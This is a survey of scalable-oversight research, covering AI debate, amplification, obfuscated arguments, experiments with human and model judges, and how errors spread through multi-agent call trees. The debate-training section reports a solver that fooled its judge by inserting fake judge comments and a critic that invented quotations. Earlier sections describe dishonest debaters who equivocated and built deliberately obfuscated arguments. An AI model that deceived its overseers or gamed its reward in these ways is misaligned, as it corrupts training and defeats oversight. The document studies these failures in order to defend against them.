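Debate and HCH both rely on a hard question resting on a tree of easier ones. Debate needs a tree to exist in which the right answer follows from subclaims, those follow from smaller subclaims, and the judge can check every leaf. HCH also needs its agents to find that tree, starting with the question alone and working out what to ask before they know the answer.

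In a debate, the agents may already know the answer and can plan the argument backwards from it. If they dispute a theorem about matrices, one agent may challenge the line λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾, which a judge can check with school algebra without knowing what the theorem means. Beth Barnes, who studied debate at OpenAI, compared debate with amplification on the podcast AXRP (2021), using the example of choosing a destination. Amplification passes the sub-tasks to a model, while debate has two models each propose a destination and criticise the other's.

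This answers part of Yudkowsky's objection about Hessian-free optimisation, because nobody has to invent the method from scratch in a day. But the dispute over factored cognition remains, because the judge still has to learn enough from short messages to follow the disputed step, and some true answers may have no argument that ends in steps a layperson can check.

The judge also has to trust the claims that nobody challenged. In the prime example, the judge accepts 4 as the number of primes from 1 to 8 only because Bob didn't object. The lack of an objection is good evidence only if Bob would have found an error in the count.

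### Cross-examination

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe what happened when people played the game in 2019. The questions came from a book of physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when an ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most 10 minutes of reading. Free-form debates didn't reliably work even with capable judges who spent about an hour on them, because the dishonest debater dodged questions and steered attention away from the weak points.

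The researchers then made the debaters state a few short claims, object to each other's claims, and spend the next round on one objection. This exposed a different trick, which was to use a term with two meanings and switch between them depending on which step was attacked. In one debate, the dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. The water would spill if the displacement of the ice and air together increased, but it doesn't. The honest debater had trouble explaining the switch in meaning within the limit of 250 characters per argument.

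The remedy lets a debater use the copy and query instructions from meta-execution on an opponent. Whenever a debater writes something, the system saves that debater's state. The other debater can later ask a copy started from that state a question, such as whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it doesn't know which meaning would now be convenient. The questioner can ask roughly ten times and show the judge any of the answers.

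If a dishonest debater answers consistently about what it means, the opponent attacks whichever step is false under that meaning. If it gives two answers that contradict each other, the opponent shows them both to the judge. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes little of the judge's time.

In theory, cross-examination extends the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. It does this by letting debaters argue about objects too large to write down, such as the full memory of a long computation. A debater can only describe such an object vaguely, but its opponent can ask copies of the debater about single bits of it, which commits the debater to a specific version of the whole object.

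For human debaters, Barnes and colleagues suggested that a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the relevant statement should answer the question. This rewards debaters for leaving their teammates clear notes about what they meant.

### Arguments too large to check

Cross-examination forces a debater to commit to an argument, but the opponent still has to find its flaw. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often prevent this by building an argument whose flaw neither side can locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

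Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Standard tests quickly show that such a number isn't prime, but they don't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to show that it has no prime factors picks some number X and makes two claims:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but can't tell which without factoring the number. If the debater guesses, the opponent splits the chosen range again. The opponent can also make the same complaint about the honest argument by saying there must be a mistake somewhere in the proof that the test works.

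This example is easy to recognise as a trick, but Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe. To argue for a false conclusion F, a debater chooses a statement A that nobody in the debate can settle and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, only the second claim is false, and if A is false, only the first is. The debater can then defend each claim in the same way with a new unsettled statement. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, only one of which is false, and a judge who checks one at random will almost certainly find it correct.

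As far as the researchers could tell, a debater could build arguments like this for every physics question they had studied. Honest arguments didn't look reliably different, because they were also long and depended on many steps. In some honest arguments, the judge had to be at least 99% confident about individual steps to reach the right verdict.

The problem removes much of debate's theoretical promise. If the debaters have limited computing power, the judge can trust only conclusions whose full argument is small enough for the debaters to go through. The class of problems that debate can settle then shrinks from PSPACE or NEXP to MA, which is much like NP except that the checker may also use random numbers. Experts, like Dai's translator, often know things that they couldn't justify by writing out such an argument.

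Amplification has the same weakness. Barnes explains that the equivalent there is a tree containing questions the model can't answer. Someone who looks at only part of such a tree can't always tell it from a good one.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by dropping the repeated splitting. In the simplest version of the protocol, one agent writes out every step of its work, the other points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. The honest agent can read through the steps until it finds the mistake, so it doesn't need to guess which half of a vague claim is false.

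The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest agent and the judge. If the task takes T steps, the honest agent needs time roughly proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the task is.

People don't always agree, so a second version uses probabilities. Suppose an agent is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and it excludes one study for a clear methodological flaw. It has to estimate what share of people would agree, say three quarters. Its opponent can stop the debate there and send the question to human raters. If the share who agree is close enough to three quarters, the agent wins.

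This version requires a task that tolerates small errors in judgement. The number K measures how sensitive the task is to these errors. If the probabilities of all human answers shift by at most 1 percentage point, the probability of the final result may shift by at most about K points. The number of ratings needed doesn't depend on the task's length, but it grows with K². With the constants in the published protocol, even K = 1 requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, because the judge has to check the estimate to within a fraction of a percentage point. A practical version would have to accept much weaker guarantees.

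The larger limitation is that the agent has to write out the whole argument in steps people could check. For a big change to a program, it would have to document why every part works, in enough detail to answer any objection. Recursive debate was attractive because it let the agents skip nearly all of this. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies whether an agent can prove its work to the judge without an opponent in similar settings.

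### Putting probabilities on the pieces

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, bring the splitting back but change what the opponent has to do. Bob no longer has to find the false subclaim. He only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true. Alice, the prover, makes the argument, and each round goes like this:

1. Alice states whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
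2. She splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob, the estimator, assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
4. If these imply a different probability for the claim than Bob gave before, Alice wins the difference when she named the right direction, and loses it when she named the wrong one.
5. Alice picks a subclaim for the next round. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

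Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Under the old rules, Bob would have to guess and would usually lose. Now he can give each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. Alice has to choose one where his estimate is wrong, but she will probably pick a true one, where he is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, he is off by about 1 point. She can no longer win much this way, because she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

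The protocol guarantees that an honest Alice can earn at least a certain amount whatever Bob does, provided she can answer her own subclaims and her argument is stable. It also guarantees that if Alice is dishonest, a Bob with somewhat more computing power can keep her average winnings close to what she gets for the questions she answers correctly. This extra computing power grows very quickly with the number of subclaims per split, so splits have to stay small. The bound includes the factor 2³ᑫ for q subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

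An argument is stable if its conclusion doesn't depend too heavily on any few subclaims. More precisely, it is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all q of its subclaims, ρ equals q, the worst possible value.

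For a program, Alice might meet this condition by supplying many overlapping tests, so that Bob's doubts about any one of them matter little. A long proof in which each step depends on the last is much less suitable. If Alice's argument is true but unstable, Bob can get it rejected by slightly doubting many steps. The designers chose to reject such arguments because neither agent could tell them apart from a false argument with a hidden flaw.

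The guarantee may also be hard to use in training. An honest Alice's guaranteed winnings shrink by a factor of ρ with each extra level. With ρ = 4 and ten levels, they are about one four-millionth of what can be won in a single final round, so a training algorithm would have to detect a very weak signal. An earlier version of the proof contained an error, which three of the authors found and fixed by changing the definition of stability. The protocol is an advance on the problem of obfuscated arguments, but it covers only questions that have stable arguments, and nobody knows how many important questions do.

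### Human judges

Recent experiments mostly test a simpler setup than these protocols. The judge reads all of a short exchange, and the debaters don't narrow their dispute down to one leaf.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar scientific topics, such as supersonic aircraft. About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. The judges then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each taking three turns of up to 100 words, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, where a single model argued for one randomly chosen side and answered the judge's questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change.

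The debate result is encouraging but small. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 15 more were right after the debate than before it. Accuracy after the debate was 57.6%, much closer to the 50% expected from guessing between two options than to the 90% that Barnes and colleagues wanted. In groups that combined their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also tested whether reading one debate helped people answer a related question, but the rise from 50.6% to 58.4% was not statistically significant.

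A debater's style can also sway people's judgments. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in detective stories. In some debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as technical jargon, logical fallacies or needless length, while the facts of the case stayed the same. This shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulative side, whether it accused the culprit or an innocent person.

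The experiment can't show which trick works, since none had a significant effect alone. Liu and colleagues also kept only debates in which the manipulation had already swayed at least one of six language models, so the figure probably overstates the effect of an average attempt. This selection is fairly realistic for training, though, because a model rewarded for winning would also keep the tricks that work.

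### Weaker models as judges

If models do the judging, developers can run far more debates. Carro and colleagues got mixed results when they used models as judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after it read debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Adding more model judges didn't significantly help.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a copy of that model, acting as critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The table shows how much the judge's score (macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions) improved when it heard from the critic as well as the proposer.

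| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in points |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes are not statistically significant. In those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. In the other three pairs, the critic was better at this than the judge, and the judge checked its objections. The gain came mainly from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions, which matters for training because accepting them rewards the model for bad work.

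This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs, but developers could test for both conditions before they rely on debate. The experiment also found that a single critique, which is cheaper to run, did as well as a longer exchange with rebuttals. This means the gains came from having a second opinion, and they provide no evidence that agents can narrow a dispute step by step.

Having two agents oppose each other may not always be the best way to use them. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the agents worked through their disagreement together before the judge decided. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average than they did with debate, but stronger judges did 2.8% to 3.7% worse. Stronger judges can apparently learn something from the conflict. The comparison across judges used only one pair of debating models.

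### Training against an opponent

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, so the most relevant experiments are the ones where agents learn from winning and losing. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found a small but significant gain in judge accuracy on questions about stories the judge couldn't read. Some of that gain may come from debaters quoting the hidden text, which wouldn't help a judge who already has all the facts.

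*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test at Google DeepMind in which the judge could see everything. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems. Its only reward came from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that judged whether its solutions were correct. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which argued in at most 150 words that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times, and if six votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

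Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge or the critic. Thirty percent of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of its solutions. Its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held up.

| Source of reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
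| :- | :- |
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The gain at the peak is only 2 points, but the stability is more valuable because, on tasks without known answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and they should stop training. In debate, even a solver told to give wrong answers learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, since correct solutions were easier to defend. Kenton and colleagues describe this as a mild test, because a prompt is easier to override than dishonesty that a model has learned.

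The critic was less trustworthy. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for length. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply made this weaker judge more reliable, so rebuttals can help in training even though Elasky and colleagues saw no benefit from them in single debates.

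Other training results are less favourable. Kenton and colleagues report that a similar experiment by Wells and others in 2026 raised accuracy, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. Gould and others approximated training by generating many arguments and keeping the best. They found that adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little.

Kenton and colleagues also used the correct answers to train a critic directly, and it learned to recognise wrong solutions well. But when they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge rarely changed its verdicts or gave inconsistent ones. The central claim of debate is that lies are easier to refute than to tell, but here the critic often identified the correct answer and still had trouble getting the judge to accept it.

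## How errors spread through the tree and how they are caught

A debate tests one disputed answer at a time, but a large tree contains hundreds of answers that nobody disputes, and the final answer may depend on all of them. Suppose a task needs 100 calls, each call is right 99% of the time, and mistakes in different calls are independent. The chance that all 100 are right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

One repair is to put every question to three copies of the agent and take the majority answer. If each copy is wrong with probability ε, at least two of the three are wrong with probability

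3ε² − 2ε³

This is about 0.03% when ε is 1%. All 100 majorities are then right 97% of the time, at three times the cost.

A leader can also check the replies. If it catches and corrects nine out of ten wrong ones, the error rate per call falls to 0.1%, and all 100 replies are right 90% of the time. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models this kind of check and cites measured "error amplification" factors of 17.2 for subagents that work independently and 4.4 for teams with a central leader. The figures appear to come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), which defines one such factor as the team's error rate divided by a single agent's and another as a measure of extra work due to poor coordination. Since no error rate can exceed 100%, a 17.2-fold increase would require the single agent to fail less than 6% of the time. The figures therefore probably describe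 extra work and are weak evidence about wrong answers.

### Copies that share a mistake

The 97% figure holds if the three copies make their mistakes independently. Copies of one model often don't, since an ambiguous book title that misleads one will probably mislead all three. The table shows the chance that all 100 calls are right when the three copies share some of their mistakes.

| Share of mistakes that all copies make together | One copy per call | Majority of three | Majority of unlimited copies |
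| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| None | 37% | 97% | 100% |
| One tenth | 37% | 88% | 90% |
| Half | 37% | 60% | 61% |
| All | 37% | 37% | 37% |

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a general formula. If N voters are each right with probability p, and ρ is the average correlation between them, the variance of the share of right votes is

p(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

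With independent voters, the variance of the average vote shrinks towards zero as N grows. With a fixed positive correlation ρ, it levels off at p(1 − p)ρ, so N correlated votes are worth only N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine language-model judges, so their votes were worth 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

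Copies of the same model often make the same mistake, and reasoning can make their wrong answers more likely to match. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, drew eight answers per problem from Qwen3 models and measured how often two wrong answers to a problem matched. On graduate-level science questions with four options, wrong answers from the 32B model matched 61% of the time, while random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. When the model reasoned before answering, the figure rose to 74%. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so voting remained about as useful overall.

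Using different models may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

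A leader that gets the same reply from three copies should therefore be more confident than with one reply, but much less confident than the formula for independent errors suggests. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls agreement "graded evidence, not certification". On questions that most copies get wrong, voting makes errors more likely. If each copy is independently wrong 60% of the time and all wrong copies give the same answer, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time.

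### Reliability amplification

In iterated amplification, errors also build up from one round to the next, because each new model learns from the answers of the previous tree. Christiano therefore proposed a second procedure, reliability amplification, to lower the chance that an agent goes wrong at random. (Security amplification deals with inputs that corrupt an agent every time.) For a single decision, it works like this:

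1. Three agents discuss the task.
2. Each agent proposes an action.
3. Each agent votes for every proposal it approves of.
4. The system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

If 1% of agents are bad, about 3% of trios contain one bad agent and about 0.03% contain two or more. Picking a proposal at random would leave the failure rate at 1%, so the procedure helps only if good agents can recognise a bad proposal. If they do so half the time, the failure rate falls to about 0.5%. If they always do, it falls to about 0.03%, as with the majority vote.

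Ordinary voting relies on there being one right answer that all working copies will give. Christiano gives the example of a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each agent picks an answer at random. If the agents with good answers can't agree on one, voting can't bring the failure rate below 1%. A task with several steps is harder still, because the agents have to agree on a plan as well as a first action. Otherwise they depend on whichever agent proposed that action, and the others can't take over if that agent fails later.

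The agents also need roughly equal abilities, because a bad agent that is much more capable than the others could vote for a proposal that looks good but has a flaw they won't notice. Discussion also leaves each agent less time for the task.

Voting can keep up with the errors that a growing tree adds only if the model's error rate starts low enough. A tree of 100 calls multiplies a small error rate ε by about 100, and a perfect three-way vote on each call replaces ε with about 3ε². Together they turn ε into about 300ε², which is an improvement only if ε is below 1/300, or about 0.33%. A model that starts at 1% goes to 3% after one round and to more than 20% after two, while one that starts at 0.1% goes to 0.03% and then to 0.003%. Christiano reached the same conclusion in general terms. He wrote that amplification can make agents more capable and more reliable at once if the first agents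 are reliable enough and can recognise each other's good proposals, which he thought plausible but not certain. If they can't, he wrote, cascading failures could be fatal to the whole approach.

### Corrections after the reply

A vote takes place before a reply goes up the tree, whereas Ought's open workspaces also allow corrections afterwards. Ought noted that this resembles reliability amplification but left open exactly how the two are related.

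A simple model shows what the method needs. Suppose each visitor to a workspace repairs a wrong reply with probability f and spoils a right one with probability b. After many visits, the share of right replies settles at

f / (f + b)

If visitors repair half of the wrong replies and spoil 1% of the right ones, the share of right replies settles at 98%, which is worse than the 99% from a single call. To beat 99%, these visitors must spoil fewer than about one right reply in 200. Letting workers pass, as Ought does, should help if they can tell when a reply is already good.

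Agents that keep exchanging messages can also spread mistakes. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models this much as epidemiologists model an infection. Let β be the chance that an agent adopts an error across one connection in a round, and δ the chance that an agent with the error drops it. In the early rounds, the error spreads if

β × ρ(A) > δ

Here ρ(A), the spectral radius, measures how densely the agents are connected. It is 3 for a leader that exchanges messages with nine subagents, and 9 for a group chat of ten agents. If β is 10%, an error dies out when agents drop it more than 30% of the time in the leader's group, or more than 90% of the time in the group chat. In a tree where replies only go up, ρ(A) is 0. An error can still reach the root leader, but it can't circulate and grow.

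### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tests the limits of voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). In earlier tests, language models working alone nearly always failed with more than five or six discs.

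Their system, MAKER, gives each agent one move to make. The agent receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the discs. The strategy is to move the smallest disc one peg clockwise on every second move and, in between, to make the only legal move with a different disc. The agent replies with its move and the resulting position, which go to the next agent. The agents therefore form a long chain rather than a branching tree, and one wrong position would ruin every step after it.

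To prevent this, the system keeps asking new copies until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each copy is right with probability p and all wrong copies give the same answer, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

The chance of completing s steps is this number raised to the power s. The lead needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of s. If each copy is right 99% of the time and the goal is a 95% chance of finishing without an error, the lead needed grows as follows.

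| Steps | Lead needed |
| :- | :- |
| 100 | 2 votes |
| 10,000 | 3 votes |
| 1 million | 4 votes |
| 1 billion | 6 votes |

The size of the pieces matters much more. If an agent makes each move correctly with probability p, an answer of m moves is right with probability pᵐ. At 99% per move, an answer of 100 moves is right 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 moves is right about once in 23,000 tries. At 1,000 moves, two copies would hardly ever agree on the right answer, so the system would need an enormous number of votes. Giving each agent one move is the cheapest choice in this model, although it requires a million separate votes.

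MAKER also discards replies that look unreliable and asks again. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Badly formatted replies often contained confused reasoning, so the system discarded those too. When software repaired the format instead, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps. Developers who quietly fix a subagent's malformed reply may therefore be hiding a sign that its content is wrong.

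The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake using GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, and a required lead of three votes. This is evidence that good error correction can matter more than a stronger model, at least when the steps are clear.

One move came closer to failing than the others and took 18 votes. In the published examples of its two wrong answers, the agents read the position backwards, mistook the largest disc on a peg for the top one, and proposed the same illegal move. The votes for this shared mistake were split only because the agents happened to write the moved disc at opposite ends of the list, which made their answers count as different. An earlier check on 10,000 moves had found none that two independent runs both got wrong. But at about one error per thousand moves, each run would contain only around ten errors, so the check could easily have missed a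 few moves like this one.

The puzzle is a favourable case for several reasons. The prompt contains the strategy, so no agent has to work out how to split the task. Each agent needs only the current position and the previous move as context. Each step has one right answer, and software can compare answers character by character, so the agents never have to negotiate a consensus as they do in Christiano's procedure. The researchers also knew the right answers, so they could measure the error rate beforehand. Meyerson and colleagues describe the result as a test of execution rather than insight.

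A preliminary experiment on multiplication used something closer to a question tree. Agents proposed ways to split a problem into two parts, other agents voted on the proposals, and the system repeated this for each part. With enough votes, it solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. Here the agents found the splits themselves, but the methods for splitting a multiplication are well known.

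### Correct answers to the wrong questions

Voting on subagents' replies can't correct for a badly divided question. One question Zhu and colleagues used to test ReDel was about the total number of employees of the world's five largest banks. Suppose the leader asks for each bank's worldwide headcount and the headcounts of its subsidiaries, then adds them all up. Even if every subagent answers correctly and every vote is unanimous, the total counts many subsidiary employees twice.

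*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that checking each component can't replace checking the whole system, because accidents can happen even when every component works as designed. Ought's "reflect" instruction, which returns a pointer to the call tree, is meant for such cases. For example, an agent can use it to ask whether any part of the computation searched through more than a million possibilities. But Ought doubted that agents who each see a small part could reason well about a large tree, since reasoning about the tree may be as hard as the original task.

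The leader can make the mistake easier to find by writing in each brief how it will use the reply. If it writes "I will add this figure to the subsidiaries' headcounts", a subagent that reads in the annual report that the figure already includes them can object. Subagents would have no reason to object if they were asked only for the number.

A leader can also overlook that one part of a split depends on another. The subagents can't look up the five headcounts until someone has established which banks are the largest, and whether that means by assets or by market value. A leader that starts all the subagents at once has to fill in the list from memory, much as GPT-5 guessed what kind of work *The Night We Met* was. A brief that only names the banks hides this guess. If the brief also stated whether the list came from memory or from subagent 1's reply, its reader would know how much to trust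 it.

Duplicated work seems less serious, since it mostly wastes calls. It becomes harmful when the leader counts two replies as independent confirmation although both subagents read the same outdated page. The leader can spot this if the replies list their sources. It can also prevent the duplication by telling each subagent what the others are doing.

Agents would avoid some of these errors if they asked more questions. A subagent that doesn't know what "largest" means can ask the leader instead of silently choosing a meaning. For this to work, the subagent needs a way to reply that the task is unclear, such as an "unclear task" status, and the leader needs to treat the question as useful work rather than a failure.

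### Delegating everything or nothing

Zhu and colleagues also counted ReDel's two typical failures. In overcommitment, an agent takes on too much, fills its context window and may lose track of the question. In undercommitment, an agent only passes its task on, often because it wrongly concludes that it lacks the right tools and predicts that the next agent will have them. The table shows how often each failure occurred on questions that combine facts from many Wikipedia pages (FanOutQA), travel planning (TravelPlanner) and tasks on websites (WebArena).

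| | FanOutQA | TravelPlanner | WebArena |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-4o, overcommitment | 22.7% | 41.1% | 31.3% |
| GPT-4o, undercommitment | 11.3% | 0.5% | 44.8% |
| GPT-3.5, overcommitment | 40.8% | 96.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-3.5, undercommitment | 1.1% | 0% | 17.7% |

These are rough estimates, because software identified the patterns from the shape of the call tree. It counted any tree with at most two agents as overcommitment, even if the task was easy enough for one subagent. It counted a chain of three or more agents with no branches as undercommitment. The stronger model delegated more, which made overcommitment less common and undercommitment more common. Both models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but an overseer can still look for both shapes.

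The leader sees much less than the overseer. An overcommitted subagent may return a tidy summary of whatever is left in its context, which looks like a normal reply unless the leader compares it with the original question. For undercommitment, ReDel blocks an agent from passing on its exact instructions and tells it to do the work itself or split it up. This didn't eliminate the problem, and such a rule can't stop an agent that rewords its instructions, although anyone comparing the two briefs would notice. A list of each subagent's tools would also help, because it would contradict the false belief about tools that often starts the chain of delegation.

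### Trusting a confident reply

A leader may also accept a wrong reply because it sounds certain. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which agents worked one after another, and the later ones committed to a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. In another case, agents criticised each other's forecasts and persuaded a correct minority to change its view.

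Asking agents how confident they are may not help a leader catch errors. Across 280 combinations of methods, models and tests, Althoubi found no method of giving more weight to confident answers that did significantly better than plain majority voting. The probability a model assigned to its own answer predicted correct answers when the model didn't reason first, but wrong answers when it did. These signals came from models' outputs and internal probabilities, so a subagent's written "70% sure" might work differently, but a leader shouldn't assume that it does.

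Attached evidence is still the better safeguard, because the leader can check a sentence quoted from a bank's annual report. When a subagent returns only a number, the leader can only ask again, and another copy of the model may repeat the mistake.

### How common the failures are

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most widely used count of such failures. The researchers read more than 200 records of agent teams working on programming, mathematics and other tasks, and sorted the failures into 14 types. Three people who labelled the same 15 records agreed closely. The table gives each type's share of all the failures. The message features in the last column are suggestions that the researchers did not test.

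| Failure | Share | What could expose it in the messages |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Repeating finished steps | 17.1% | A list of completed work in each brief |
| Acting against one's own reasoning | 14.0% | A record of actions next to the stated plan |
| Not asking for clarification | 11.7% | Stated assumptions, and a reply format that allows questions |
| Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.0% | The requirements, answered one by one in the reply |
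| Not recognising when to stop | 9.8% | A written stopping condition |
| Stopping too early | 7.8% | A list of unfinished parts |
| Drifting off the task | 7.2% | The original question next to the current one |
| Missing or incomplete checks | 6.8% | The output of each check |
| Wrong checks | 6.7% | The evidence itself, so that another agent can check it |
| Five rarer types | 8.0% | |

The shares are rough, since a second diagram in the same paper gives 2.1% instead of 11.7% for failures to ask for clarification, and 13.6% instead of 6.7% for wrong checks. The systems ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3, and several of the failures, such as acting against one's own reasoning, can also happen to a single agent. Cemri and colleagues expect that better models alone won't solve these problems, because many come from how developers organise the agents. Their changes to roles and structure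 helped somewhat, by up to 15.6% for one system, but didn't make the teams reliable.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds failures that occur when agents keep their information private. A "silent lead" resembles Cemri and colleagues' failure to ask for clarification, and "delegation without integration" resembles ignoring another agent's input. According to its taxonomy, repeated steps as Cemri and colleagues defined them require a shared process, so they don't occur when each agent has its own context. But Anthropic's subagents had separate contexts and still duplicated each other's searches, so private contexts seem to change the form of the repetition without removing it.

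Counting failures doesn't show where an error entered or which agent could have stopped it. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, using newer models, including Qwen3.5-122B. They ran the same question twice, once normally and once with an error planted in an agent's input, and compared every message. From these paired runs, they estimated how much of an error each agent passes on. For example, if a subagent passes on 80% of an error and its leader passes on 50% of what it receives, 40% of the original error reaches the final answer. If the same error reaches the leader through two subagents, their contributions add up.

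These estimates predicted quite well which combinations of team and planted error would be most affected. The predicted and measured rankings had an average correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a statistical model that skipped the individual agents. Yu and colleagues then looked for the agent whose work had deteriorated more than the errors it received could explain, and gave that agent retrieved evidence. Accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points over teams without retrieval, using 16% more tokens. Some of that gain must come from the evidence itself, whichever agent receives it. Planted false statements may also be easier to trace than a leader's bad split, which need not put a false statement in any message.

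## What an overseer can see and who is responsible

Yu and colleagues could trace a planted error through a team of agents because they had every message the agents sent. A complete call tree gives an overseer the same material. Users of deployed tools see much less unless they look for more. Claude Code's main transcript shows each delegation as one row with the subagent's name and a few words about the task. Anthropic's example is "code-improver(Suggest code improvements)", which could look the same whether the leader had asked for tidier variable names or a rewrite of the login system.

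### Turning the tree into data

Ought's "reflect" instruction lets agents inspect the record too. An agent can pass other agents a pointer to the whole tree along with a question, such as how much of the budget went to each kind of operation. The answer might show that one branch used nearly all the budget on repeated searches.

If the tree includes the agents above the one that gave the instruction, "reflect" can also replace some questions to the leader. Suppose a subagent has calculated the area of a field but doesn't know which unit to use. It can start another agent that looks higher in the tree, sees what the answer is for, and replies "m²". This gives up some of the protection that low-bandwidth oversight was meant to provide, because an agent has to read the purpose that the leader had kept out of the brief.

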